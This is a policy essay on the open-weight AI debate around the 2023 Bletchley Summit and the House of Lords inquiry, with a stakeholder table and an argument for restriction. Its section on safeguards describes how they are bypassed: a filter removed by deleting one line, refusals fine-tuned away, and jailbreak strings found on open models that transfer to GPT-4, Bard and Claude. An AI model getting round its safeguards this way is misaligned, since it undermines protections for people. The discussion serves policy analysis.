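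Clegg's argument that Llama 2 was safe to publish because it was stupid does not justify publishing a clever successor. In practice Meta, like Google, was deciding model by model. GPB's *Meta president of global affairs Nick Clegg expresses confidence* notes that the company had already dropped a plan to publish Voicebox, which imitates human voices, for fear that people would use it to deceive. Clegg told the broadcaster that he believed in "the wisdom of crowds", meaning that an "army of experts" could watch how people used Llama 2.

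In its evidence of 1 September, Hugging Face, whose website depends on developers publishing their models, said that every level of openness had drawbacks. The developer of a fully closed model may lack outside experts to find its faults. People can still produce disinformation with a hosted model, though the developer can learn from their feedback. A fully open model helps researchers, but people may misuse it. The company wanted rules in proportion to a model's use, taking account of the sector, the risk and the number of users, and asked the government to consult open-source developers when it designed exemptions.

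OpenUK (2024), which represents British businesses that work with open technology, went further and called the risks of open language models "largely the same as for closed systems". Its evidence is undated and may have been written after the Summit, but it had already acted on this view in July 2023 by partnering with Meta on Llama 2. OpenUK accepted that openness may help bad actors but argued that they can generally get hold of new technology anyway, citing the LLaMA leak.

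The leak is a poor example because it shows what happens when a company hands out files, which is little evidence of whether criminals can get at a model that stays on its owner's servers. OpenUK was more persuasive about the law. It argued that a single rule for everything people call "open source" would be a mistake, just as a single rule for lorries, cars and bicycles would be. It preferred a code of conduct and the existing laws on how people use technology.

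### Competition as the larger worry

Several contributors saw a market with too few companies as the main danger in AI. The Competition and Markets Authority, the British regulator that polices monopolies, published its first review of foundation models on 18 September. It wanted "a range of models pushing at the frontier", some open-source and some closed. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee later quoted those words. The regulator's proposed principles for the market included a lasting diversity of business models. It limited the review to competition and consumer protection, and left questions such as security to others.

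The competition authority wanted open models at the frontier, but the Summit's organisers thought the danger lay there. A government worried about misuse may prefer that only a few careful companies have the strongest models. The authority's review also used "open source" loosely. One of its diagrams defined the term as models "released as trained weights", without mentioning licences or training data.

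The same diagrams showed two ways of organising the industry. One large company may own the computers, the model and the finished product, or different firms may supply each part. The second arrangement gives newcomers more places to enter the market, but Brooks had warned that it could leave nobody clearly responsible for safety.

Brooks thought the competition problem was urgent. He told the peers that the digital economy had ended up with "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers", and he asked the government to make open innovation and competition an explicit aim of its AI policy. France had just put €40 million into open-source development. Lawrence said that open-source software had enabled the young Google to compete with Microsoft. He said that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, saw backing the large technology companies as the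 only way forward. Lawrence thought backing them would lead to "autocracy by the back door".

The American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made the accusation more bluntly, warning the peers against letting large AI businesses set up a "government-protected cartel" based on speculative claims about risk. The firm invests in start-ups that such a cartel would hurt. In its undated submission, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, it also made two arguments that do not depend on its own profits. The first was that universities cannot afford to train large models, so their researchers could hardly take part in the field without published ones. The second was that heavy regulation might give China the lead in AI. That argument supports building models in Britain or America more than it supports publishing them, since anyone in China can download a published model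 too.

Llama 2's licence restricted some commercial uses. OpenUK warned that a company that publishes a model on such terms may end up controlling the businesses that depend on it, and has a commercial interest in keeping the meaning of "open" vague. OpenUK had still supported the launch of Llama 2 as a step in the right direction, and it credited Meta for describing the model on its website as "open innovation" and not open source.

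Companies that own text and pictures had their own reasons to distrust exemptions. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, warned the committee against "gaps in the fabric of regulations" that might let open models escape obligations. At the time, it was suing Stability AI for training an image generator on its pictures.

### The argument in public

In late September, protesters gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco to demand that it stop publishing its models' weights. They condemned its releases as "irreversible proliferation", the phrase Hogarth had used to the peers two weeks before. In the same few days, Elizabeth Seger and others published a long paper on the risks of open-sourcing the most capable models, which gave people who favoured restriction a much fuller case.

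On the weekend before the Summit, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were lobbying for rules that would amount to regulatory capture. He argued that if campaigns based on fear succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he called a catastrophe. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of this. He counted misuse among the dangers and said it raised the question of who should have access to such systems. By 1 November he had called Meta's criticisms "preposterous", according to a Bloomberg headline that the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cites.

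The quarrel between LeCun and Hassabis was bitter partly because each accused the other's employer of putting profit first. Their underlying disagreement was about timing. LeCun thought language models were nowhere near having the abilities that would make them a threat to humanity, so rules made now would protect only companies. Hassabis thought it would be too late to start making rules once models had those abilities. No evidence available to either of them in October 2023 could have settled this, because it depended on what the next few generations of models would do.

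Other critics thought both men were discussing the wrong thing. On 30 October more than a hundred organisations and individuals, brought together by the Trades Union Congress and two campaign groups, wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the Summit was a missed opportunity. They complained that it had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. They wrote that many people were already being harmed when an algorithm fired them or marked them down when they applied for a loan, and that small businesses and artists were losing out to a few large companies.

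McQuillan, of Goldsmiths, University of London, had sent the peers a harsher version of this in *LLMs Select Committee Submission* at the start of September. He did not expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence, but he feared that politicians would use the sense of emergency around them to change society without democratic debate. He did not think publishing models would help either, and called the narrative around open-source AI "a complete red herring".

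On 31 October, the day before the Summit opened, supporters of openness published Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. They accepted that criminals could abuse open models and that badly prepared developers could misapply them, but said the same was true of closed models. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and called the idea that only tight private control could prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They wanted more independent research, more help for regulators and lower barriers for new companies. The statement concluded that openness is "an antidote, not a poison" for safety and security. It eventually had 1,821 signatories.

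In this statement, supporters of open models argued that openness improves safety, instead of answering safety concerns with appeals to innovation or growth. But the position they attacked had few defenders in Britain. Google and Microsoft had praised open technology in general, Hogarth had listed the faults of closed models, and the view that Lawrence attributed to Schmidt came closest to a belief in private control. The signatories admitted to holding "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", and they avoided the hardest question, which was whether a model that could help someone build a biological weapon should be public. Brooks, who had more to lose, had already told the peers that such a model would need testing before release.

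### Positions and interests

| Who | View of open release | Main ground | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth, for the taskforce | Useful, but impossible to reverse and risky for powerful models | National security | Had to show results by November; had given up his shares in AI companies |
| Google and Microsoft | Good in general; powerful models need more guardrails | Security | Sold access to closed models |
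| Meta | Safe for the models of 2023 | Outside scrutiny; fear of concentrated power | Gained from outsiders' improvements and from weaker rivals |
| Stability AI | Can be safe; test the most capable models first | Competition and national independence | Published open models |
| Hugging Face | A scale with risks at both ends | Research and accountability | Hosted other developers' models |
| OpenUK | About as risky as closed release | Competition and skills | Represented open-technology businesses; partnered with Meta |
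| Andreessen Horowitz | Governments should not restrict it on speculative grounds | Competition, research, rivalry with China | Invested in AI start-ups |
| Competition and Markets Authority | Wanted open and closed models at the frontier | Competition | A legal duty to protect competition |
| Lawrence | Security concerns are real, but so is the danger of control by large companies | Democracy | Independent witness, in a professorship that DeepMind had funded |
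| Getty Images | No exemption from the rules | Rights | Licensed photographs; was suing Stability AI |
| Union and civil society letter | Not the main issue | Present harm to workers and communities | Spoke for members and causes that the Summit had left out |
| McQuillan | A distraction | Democratic control | Academic critic of AI |
| Signatories of Mozilla's statement | Necessary for safety | Scrutiny and competition | Mixed |

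Many of those listed in this table took positions that suited their interests. Companies that sold closed models stressed security, and companies that published models or invested in newcomers stressed competition. But this is only a rough match, and sorting everyone into an open camp and a closed camp would misplace some of the most interesting people.

The signatories of Mozilla's statement could agree that secrecy was bad for safety without agreeing on what companies should owe the public, or on whether Meta was part of the solution. They included LeCun, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, three people from the French model developer Mistral, and France's digital minister. Joy Buolamwini, known for exposing racial bias in face recognition, also signed, as did Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, whose colleagues had argued in August that open models do little by themselves to reduce the power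 of large companies.

The government's Summit papers treated the spread of powerful models as a threat, but the government was also a possible user of open ones. At the end of the Lords hearing, the chair asked Hogarth whether there would ever be a British sovereign language model. He replied that training a frontier model would cost about $100 million of public money, and that it might be cheaper to improve an older open-source model.

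## What the Summit and Parliament concluded about open models

The Summit ended on 2 November 2023 without a common position on open models. Three of the eight roundtable chairs mentioned open models in their reports, but the declaration that governments signed did not. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee rejected a ban, asked for stronger protection of competition, and wanted officials to review which models were safe to publish. Ministers agreed with much of this but put off legislation.

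### The roundtables

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the main points from the first day's roundtables. Officials had discussed these points with each chair. The government published the summaries as host of the Summit and said they were not government policy. The summaries do not record who made which point or how many delegates agreed.

Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, chaired the session on unpredictable advances, and his summary covers open models in the most detail. According to the summary, open models provide transparency and help research, but nobody can withdraw a model with dangerous capabilities after its release. This "merits particular concern" because people could misuse such a model, though the summary also includes a call for an open discussion of risks and benefits.

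Yi's delegates also expected new models to keep surprising their developers. They thought models can connect to so many other systems that it is hard to anticipate the results before release. If a developer can neither foresee what a model will do nor take it back, testing before release is the only protection. But testers can only look for abilities they have thought of. Yi's argument therefore supports a cautious, staged release better than it supports testing a model once and then publishing it.

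Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, chaired the session on international cooperation. He wrote in his summary that many more countries will soon host frontier systems, "including open-source models which can quickly spread". He gave this as a reason for governments to act together and proposed no rule.

Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the scientists' discussion. In her summary, she said that "we need to discuss open and closed release but not too heatedly" and that the size of the model matters. This suggests that the scientists, like Ben Brooks of Stability AI, would have treated the largest models differently from the rest.

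Two other points in McLean's summary would be awkward for open developers. The scientists wanted "non-removable off switches", which nobody knows how to build into a model that other people can alter. They also thought the burden of proving safety should stay with the companies that sell AI. The summary also warns against the concentration of power seen with the internet, but does not mention that open models might reduce this danger.

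Rebecca Finlay's session on national policy had open-source models on its agenda, but her summary does not mention them. The session was the obvious place for a recommendation, so the delegates may have disagreed or run out of time. The session on companies' safety policies, chaired by the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called for better cybersecurity and for preparing society for a world where "proliferation of capable AI systems is the norm". This suggests that some delegates doubted that anyone could keep such systems closed for long.

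Participants told Politico that they had discussed open source heavily, but the summaries contain little about it. Politico's briefing *OPEN SEASON* (2023) counted seven mentions, of which two are agenda items and three come from one paragraph by Yi.

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed, does not mention open models. It assigns developers of the most powerful systems a particularly strong responsibility for safety, without distinguishing those who publish weights from those who keep them private. The signatories also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. This omission of openness probably made the text easier to agree on, since France was funding open models while other signatories worried about their spread.

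### Remarks around the Summit

Dame Wendy Hall, one of the sharpest British critics of open release, told Politico that there was "no real consensus" on open source at the roundtables she attended. In July she had compared the release of Llama 2 to handing out a template for a nuclear bomb. She now said the case for open source was "a bit like saying anyone can have a gun", but she was not asking for a ban, which she said would give all the power to the big companies.

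Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, was much more favourable to open models. He said he had seen tiny start-ups become billion-dollar companies within months by building on open source, and he thought there was "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way". His argument was economic and did not address misuse, which his government had put on the Summit's agenda.

Amanda Brock, the chief executive of OpenUK, spoke at the AI Fringe, a series of public events held alongside the Summit. She argued that open models make systemic failure less likely, because fewer organisations then depend on one company's model. This safety argument works only if people use a variety of open models, because if most of them build on the same one, they will share its faults. Brock also said that people at the recent party conferences had told her open source needed regulation, but could not explain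 what open source was.

Peter Cihon, of the code-sharing site GitHub, suggested that anyone worried about misuse ask two questions: how much AI would add to the problem, and "What is the marginal risk of making a model openly available?" Researchers later developed the second question into a method of assessment.

Cihon supported regulation, but he wanted it to depend mainly on how people used a model, as in the European Union's AI Act, and to treat open and closed models alike. That approach suits a bank or a hospital, which a regulator can inspect, but is much less effective against an anonymous criminal who runs a model at home.

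### The hearing of 8 November

Six days after the Summit, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held a hearing on open and closed models. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, began by raising the fear that safety and testing requirements might keep out new companies and entrench the largest ones. Baroness Harding then asked, to be provocative, whether the arguments on both sides were entirely self-serving.

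Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai made the usual safety argument for openness, that more people can examine an open model and fix what they find. Adriano Koshiyama, whose company Holistic AI audits such systems, gave the counterexample of face recognition software that anyone could download from GitHub. Researchers had repeatedly found bias by race, gender and age in it, but he said nobody had fixed the bias and organisations were still using the software. The vendor of a closed product could at least pay for outside tests and accept liability.

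John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, doubted that an inspector would learn much from access to the weights, and did not want to look at "2 billion neuron weightings". He wanted developers to disclose information relevant to a particular use, such as whether the training data resembled the cases the system would handle.

These objections weaken the claim that openness by itself makes models safer. Finding a fault and repairing it are separate jobs, and an open project may have nobody responsible for repairs. But Koshiyama also had evidence in favor of openness, since his auditors had found open models much easier to examine. They had everything they needed and did not have to negotiate with a company's developers.

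Stowell asked how anyone could test a model before release if other people would fine-tune it afterwards. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that developers customarily publish a model card, which reports their own evaluations. This did not really answer the question, since a card describes the model before other people change it. McDermid thought liability should normally lie with the manufacturer, but said this became more complicated if the user had retrained the model.

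The witnesses also differed on how testing would affect competition. Draief warned that if testing became too onerous, only a few companies could afford it. McDermid thought that independent tests with published results would encourage companies to compete on safety, as crash-test ratings do for carmakers. The effect would depend largely on what the tests cost and who paid for them.

### "Open to evidence on open source"

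Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, appeared before the committee on 28 November. When Stowell asked whether the government was open to open source, Camrose replied, "We are open to evidence on open source," according to the UK Parliament transcript. He said the government would be very much in favour of open source if it were possible to "cryogenically freeze AI in its current state", but he worried that models would become ten times more powerful and fall into the wrong hands. He saw safety and innovation arguments on both sides, and said the government was still "wrestling with" the question.

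Camrose had in effect conceded that the open models of 2023 were acceptable, so the government's case for restriction rested on a forecast about later models. Those models now exist, and the open-weight models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, the best model available when he spoke.

Leading companies had voluntarily agreed to let the government test their models. Camrose said that no Chinese company had joined the scheme and that all its members were American except Mistral. Critics thought the Summit's guest list favoured large companies, but he defended it by saying that those companies were closest to building frontier models. This was a fair description of the industry in 2023, but the scheme did not include the Chinese companies that now publish the strongest open weights.

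### The Lords report

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its conclusions on 2 February 2024, after hearing 41 witnesses and reading more than 900 pages of written evidence. It discussed open models first in terms of competition and later in terms of risk.

In the chapter on competition, the committee described a contest between two kinds of business, each wanting rules that suited it. Britain had about 3,170 AI companies, 60 percent of them very small. The committee thought such an economy would do best with a mixture, in which small firms experiment with open models and a few companies, such as Google DeepMind, work at the frontier. It asked the government to make competition an explicit aim of its AI policy. It also said the government should prefer neither open nor closed models, but that its rules should not "stifle low-risk open access model providers".

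The committee called the danger of regulatory capture "real and growing". Officials lacked technical expertise and were coming to rely on people from industry, who might shape the rules without anyone intending it. Among other remedies, the committee suggested measuring how new standards affect competition, having outsiders challenge draft policies, and training officials so they depend less on companies.

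In the chapter on risk, the committee repeated the warnings that release is irreversible and safeguards can be removed, and added that no central register would show where a released model came from. It also wrote that some open models "can already be trained in just 6 hours" for a few hundred dollars. The example in its footnote is Koala, a chatbot that researchers at Berkeley made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA. Like the $100 in the Google memo, the price leaves out the cost of the original model.

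The committee gave real but limited examples of harm. After LLaMA leaked, users of the forum 4chan reportedly turned it into hate-speech chatbots within two weeks and evaded takedown notices. Criminals were making sexual images of children with legal software that they could run offline. The Internet Watch Foundation said this left "no opportunity for detection".

The committee assessed larger dangers on the government's scale, which defines a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. It thought AI was unlikely to cause one within three years, but could not rule it out as models improved and open ones spread. It expected AI mainly to make existing crimes easier in the near term.

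The committee also gave reasons to doubt that restriction would work. Hackers, spies or disgruntled employees might steal a closed model, and the Royal Academy of Engineering had pointed out that many open models would be hosted abroad, where Britain would struggle to regulate them. The committee concluded that highly capable open models posed "a credible security risk", but that "banning them entirely would be disproportionate and likely ineffective".

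Instead, the committee recommended that the new AI Safety Institute, the successor to Ian Hogarth's taskforce, find ways to identify and track models after release, standardise their documentation, and review how far it was safe to publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model. That review could have led to limits on publication. Tracking was a weaker idea because, as the committee noted, research on marking models was still at an early stage.

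The committee separately called for compulsory safety tests of the riskiest models because it thought relying on promises from a few firms would be naive. It also forecast that open models would multiply but not overtake the best closed ones within three years, and this has held up well so far.

### The government's reply

Donelan (2024) sent the government's reply in April, and Parliament published it on 2 May. She agreed that open-source AI would help competition and innovation, but saw "a balance to strike" for the most powerful models with potentially dangerous capabilities. She said any future measures would be "nuanced, targeted" and would try to spare valuable open-source work. The government thought it might eventually need binding rules for the developers of the most powerful systems, but did not want to legislate before it understood the risks.

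In her response, Stowell (2024) welcomed the assurance about open source and asked again for competition to be an explicit aim of policy. She was disappointed that the government had made no public commitment to stronger safeguards against regulatory capture, and said that declaring interests was not enough.

Donelan answered on 16 May 2024 that competition was already a core objective of the government's plan for digital regulation. She said officials were consulting OpenUK, Mozilla and GitHub, and that the institute would examine open-source systems as well as closed ones. She wrote that the government was committed to promoting open source "where it is safe to do so", but she did not explain how anyone would decide what was safe, so almost everyone in the debate could have accepted the phrase.

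### The Lords debate of November 2024

Peers debated the committee's report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024) records twelve speakers, of whom only Stowell and Lord Kamall raised government policy on open models. Stowell said the greatest danger was failing to seize AI's opportunities. She told ministers to avoid policies that would limit open-source development, and to require tests only for the largest and riskiest models.

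Kamall, another member of the committee, said that open models might make dangerous capabilities harder to control, and that closed ones might give big companies too much power. He asked what the government now thought. Lord Vallance, the science minister, did not answer that question but promised binding requirements for the "handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, and a legal basis for the AI Safety Institute.

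Camrose, now in opposition, spoke about copyright and the general approach to regulation but did not mention the question he had struggled with a year earlier. Copyright took up much more of the debate than open release did. Peers still raised extreme risks. Lord Strasburger complained that the committee had spent only seven of its 259 paragraphs on the danger of machines escaping human control.

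### How far risk dominated

The Summit discussed open models mainly in terms of risk. Yi and Cuéllar presented them chiefly as something that could spread or that nobody could withdraw. Yi's summary gave the benefits of open models half a sentence, and none of the chairs said that open models might help competition.

The Lords committee showed that the government's priorities had been moving in this direction all year. In April 2023 ministers wanted their taskforce to speed up British AI and encourage its adoption. In July they disbanded the AI Council, whose role included promoting the use of AI. In September they closed the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In November they turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, with about £400 million in funding to the end of the decade, and moved its work on adoption elsewhere.

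Hall told the committee that the government had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". McLean disagreed and said the work was still balanced, although the public rhetoric had changed. The funding supports Hall's view, but other programmes for research and adoption continued.

The committee's approach was more mixed. Its call for evidence, which SCL reproduced in *Communications and Digital Committee launches inquiry into large language models*, asked about open-source models "proliferating", a word usually associated with weapons. But its final report discussed the choice between open and closed models in 14 paragraphs under competition, and uncontrollable proliferation in only six under risk. Paragraph counts are a crude measure, but the recommendations had the same emphasis. The committee wanted competition written into policy at once, but asked only for a review of publishing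 models.

They differed over who had to prove their case. McLean's roundtable placed the burden on the companies that sell AI. Dowden placed it on anyone who wanted to restrict open source, and the committee came close to agreeing with him when it rejected a ban. Donelan seemed to return the burden to developers with the phrase "where it is safe to do so", but no rule came with it, so they could go on publishing. Much of what ministers said about open models was now about risk, but they had not decided to restrict any.

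In July 2024, experts with differing views, including Cuéllar and Solaiman, reported in a joint paper published by the Carnegie Endowment that the ideological conflict between supporters and opponents of open models was receding.

British policy has since concentrated more on security. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and serious crime, leaving aside bias and freedom of speech. That August its researchers and EleutherAI published experiments on building harder-to-remove safeguards into open-weight models. In 2026 the institute was testing how well new models could carry out cyberattacks. A year after Vallance promised binding requirements, ministers had still not introduced the bill.

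## The argument for restricting open weights

When Ian Hogarth told the peers that a closed model has something like an off switch, he was giving one part of a longer argument. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, gave the fullest version of it from the time of the Summit. Many of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. By "open-source" they meant that anyone can download a model's architecture and weights, so their argument applies to open-weight models whatever the licence. In outline, the case for restriction is:

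1. Some AI models will have capabilities that enable severe harm.
2. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
3. Safeguards do not reliably bind someone who holds the weights.
4. Defences against the harm will not adapt in time.
5. People can get most of the benefits of publication in other ways.
6. Therefore, developers should not release such models openly.

The conclusion also depends on the value judgement that avoiding the harm matters more than any benefits people would lose. A critic who weakens one premise may reduce how much restriction the argument supports without defeating it.

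### Dangerous capabilities

Seger and colleagues were concerned with extreme harm, which one definition they cite puts at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model might, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon or help someone attack a power grid. They said the models of 2023 arguably could not yet cause harm on that scale. Their evidence was mostly about the trend in what models could do. Anthropic had asked biosecurity experts to test its model Claude and had concluded that the help such models gave to people misusing biology was "likely small today" but could become serious within two to three years.

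The companies' behaviour suggests that this forecast was about right. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that began with the Bletchley summit, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

Failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding one, and an attacker needs more than instructions. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the median attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups killed nobody. Most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, do not scale to mass killing. But these attackers had no capable AI to help them, so their failures are an uncertain guide to what attackers with such help could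 do.

The claim that some future model will be dangerous is hard to deny, but a government cannot decide when to act from that claim alone. Seger and colleagues advised developers to assume that the next generation of models could pose extreme risks, though they said in a footnote that they were not predicting how risky it would be. The advice was a precaution for planning, and would have been sensible even if the next generation had turned out harmless.

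They also avoided the term "frontier", which the Summit's organisers had adopted. A model that falls behind the frontier is as dangerous as it was before, and some specialised models may be dangerous without being at the frontier. Researchers have shown, for instance, that people could repurpose AI tools from the drug industry to design chemical weapons. A rule that covered only the few most capable general models would miss both these specialised models and the older general ones.

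### Irreversibility

Seger and colleagues wrote that open release has no "undo" function. Bengio and colleagues think deleting a model from websites such as Hugging Face deters many casual misusers, even though other copies survive. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that existing rules are inadequate for open releases.

Publishing a corrected version of a model helps less than it would with ordinary software. A software update usually protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to an AI model often removes an ability, so people who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version. Seger and colleagues give the example of artists who use an image generator to make nudes. Criminals have an even stronger reason to refuse the update.

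However, many harmless acts are also irreversible, such as publishing a textbook. Models also go out of date, and the largest ones need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect that mainly well-resourced groups would be able to misuse frontier open-weight models.

Cost is a weaker barrier to misuse than it seems because running a model is far cheaper than training it. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but about $4 an hour to run on rented processors. The biggest models of 2026 cost more to run, but an attacker looking for one serious flaw in a water company's software may not need them for long.

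A model can also become more capable after its release, because people sometimes discover new abilities months later by prompting it differently or connecting it to other software. Tests at the time of release can therefore underestimate what people will eventually do with it. Because released weights cannot be recalled, a mistaken release is much more harmful, though this does not make any particular release dangerous.

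### Safeguards in the user's hands

Some safeguards are very easy to remove. Users of Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting a single line of code. Removing refusals that were trained into a model takes more work.

Publishing one company's weights can also help people get around the safeguards on another company's models. Researchers used two open-weight models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

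Most people could not strip the safeguards from a model themselves, but a skilled team can do it and post the result for everyone else. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face already has thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* notes that many developers of open models put in few guardrails to begin with. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

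Defenders of openness can reply that closed models have the same problem. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that customers can override a hosted model's refusals through the developer's own fine-tuning service, and Bengio and colleagues found more generally that attackers still often get past safeguards. The difference is therefore one of degree, but it is large because the provider of a closed model can still respond to a new attack. The case for restriction would be much weaker if developers could make safeguards that survive release, or could reliably keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.

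### Time to adapt

Computer security experts have long argued about whether to publish the flaws they find in software. Publication shows attackers where to strike, but it also lets everyone else make repairs, and for software it has often favoured the defenders. Seger and colleagues asked whether the same would be true of AI models, using a framework by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. These are their main contrasts:

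| Question | Flaw in ordinary software | Highly capable AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have found out anyway? | Probably, because such flaws are easy to find | Less likely; publication greatly increases what they know and can do |
| How hard is it to find a fix? | Relatively easy | Often slow and expensive |
| Does the fix work? | Usually completely | Often only in part, because nobody fully understands how the model works |
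| Does the fix reach users? | Easily, through automatic updates | Users may ignore or reject it |

Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publishing highly capable models would favour attackers more than publishing software does. The difference over updates is smaller than it appears in the table, since they also report that people who build on open-source software usually fail to install its patches.

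A more basic weakness of the comparison is that it focuses on repairing the model, when the best defence may be to fix weaknesses in the attacker's target. A hospital worried about AI-assisted hackers can fix security flaws in its own computers, and a published model may help it find them. The time defenders need therefore depends on the kind of attack.

Defenders may have some time to prepare for hacking. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Defenders with access to the closed models can use those months to find and patch flaws. A large software company might manage that, but a small hospital probably could not.

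In biology, defenders may have much less time than they need. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He thinks defending against it would take years even in the best case, as with the American programme to develop and distribute Covid vaccines. He says tests should determine whether this worry is justified. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that found biology already favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage.

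Governments could prepare by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, or by stockpiling medicines. Bengio and colleagues describe society's defences against AI risks as uneven and largely untested. The AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in seed grants for protecting societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes technical work on resilience.

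Alexander agrees that open-weight models will probably cause harm, but he would wait for it to happen before restricting them. He argues that governments hate paying to prevent disasters and overreact once one has occurred, so campaigners should demand early action only if the first disaster would come too late to serve as a warning. He thinks hacking would give plenty of warning. He expects the same of bioterrorism, because AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He suggests that an anthrax campaign might kill two people instead of one, and that governments would then ban everything.

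He admits that this could fail. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that the mild stage might give way to the catastrophic one before anyone attempts an attack. Open release is also irreversible, so a ban after the first attack would not recall the models that people had already downloaded. If abilities increase gradually, those models might be only a little more dangerous than the one the attacker used. But if abilities increase quickly, much more dangerous models could already be in circulation.

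### Getting the benefits another way

Seger and colleagues examined three benefits of publishing model weights: outside scrutiny, faster progress, and wider control over AI. They thought developers could provide much of this by giving selected researchers deeper access, paying the public to report faults, and letting citizens' assemblies advise on important decisions. People can sometimes benefit from a model without having it. For example, a controlled laboratory could run a model that designs drugs but can also give information about poisons, and patients everywhere could take the drugs.

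They conceded that these substitutes have shortcomings, since a company can pick friendly auditors and steer research by deciding what outsiders may see. Nothing substitutes for owning a model outright, either. Alexander argues that a user truly owns an AI only if its weights are open, and that a company can change its terms for users of closed models. The premise is therefore most convincing for scrutiny and shared benefits such as medicines, and least convincing for independence from the developer.

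### Three proposals that people confuse

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, including through sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, denied in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had ever advocated one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and asked for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

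The dispute was confusing partly because "restricting open models" can mean at least three things.

A government could restrict all open models. Hardly anyone defends this in public, and when Alexander looked for the leaders of a movement against open weights, nobody admitted to being one. The six-step argument would support this restriction only if every open model could enable severe harm, or if nobody could tell the dangerous ones from the rest. Seger and colleagues themselves called open release valuable in most cases.

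Restrictions could apply only to models above some threshold of danger. Seger and colleagues concluded that such models should stay closed "at least initially", since better defences might later make them safe to publish. Tse and colleagues propose a similar scheme, in which a developer can release green-zone models in full, must stage or limit the release of yellow-zone models, and suspends the release of red-zone models. The thresholds would be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones with the same abilities, because the developer cannot add controls later. Z.AI, which helped write the scheme, staged the release of its GLM 5.3 model. Selected security partners tested it first, customers then got access through an API, and the company published the weights last.

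A government could also require tests before release without deciding in advance what should happen to any model. That is easier to justify, since the justification depends only on a serious possibility of harm and tests that can detect it. Seger and colleagues wanted testers to be able to fine-tune a model, as an attacker would. They also saw staged release as a kind of test. If a developer keeps having to add safety measures while a model is behind an API, publishing the weights would probably lead to misuse, because users could remove those measures.

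In practice, testing is hard to separate from restriction. A test achieves little if nobody can act on a bad result, and a test that can block a release acts as a threshold for release. Even the same rule would affect open and closed models differently. A closed model might pass because its developer monitors users, while an open-weight model with the same abilities might fail. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

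How much a testing rule would restrict open models depends almost entirely on the pass mark, which Amodei's statement of his position did not specify. The rule would restrict little if most open models passed. But Alexander reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If they do, the most useful open models might soon not be among the harmless ones that Amodei praises.

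Seger and colleagues asked developers and governments to accept that some models would be too risky to publish at first. They asked developers to assess the risks, including through testing, and to consider other kinds of release. They wanted developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to agree on when to release each component of a model, and governments to enforce safety measures where the stakes were high.

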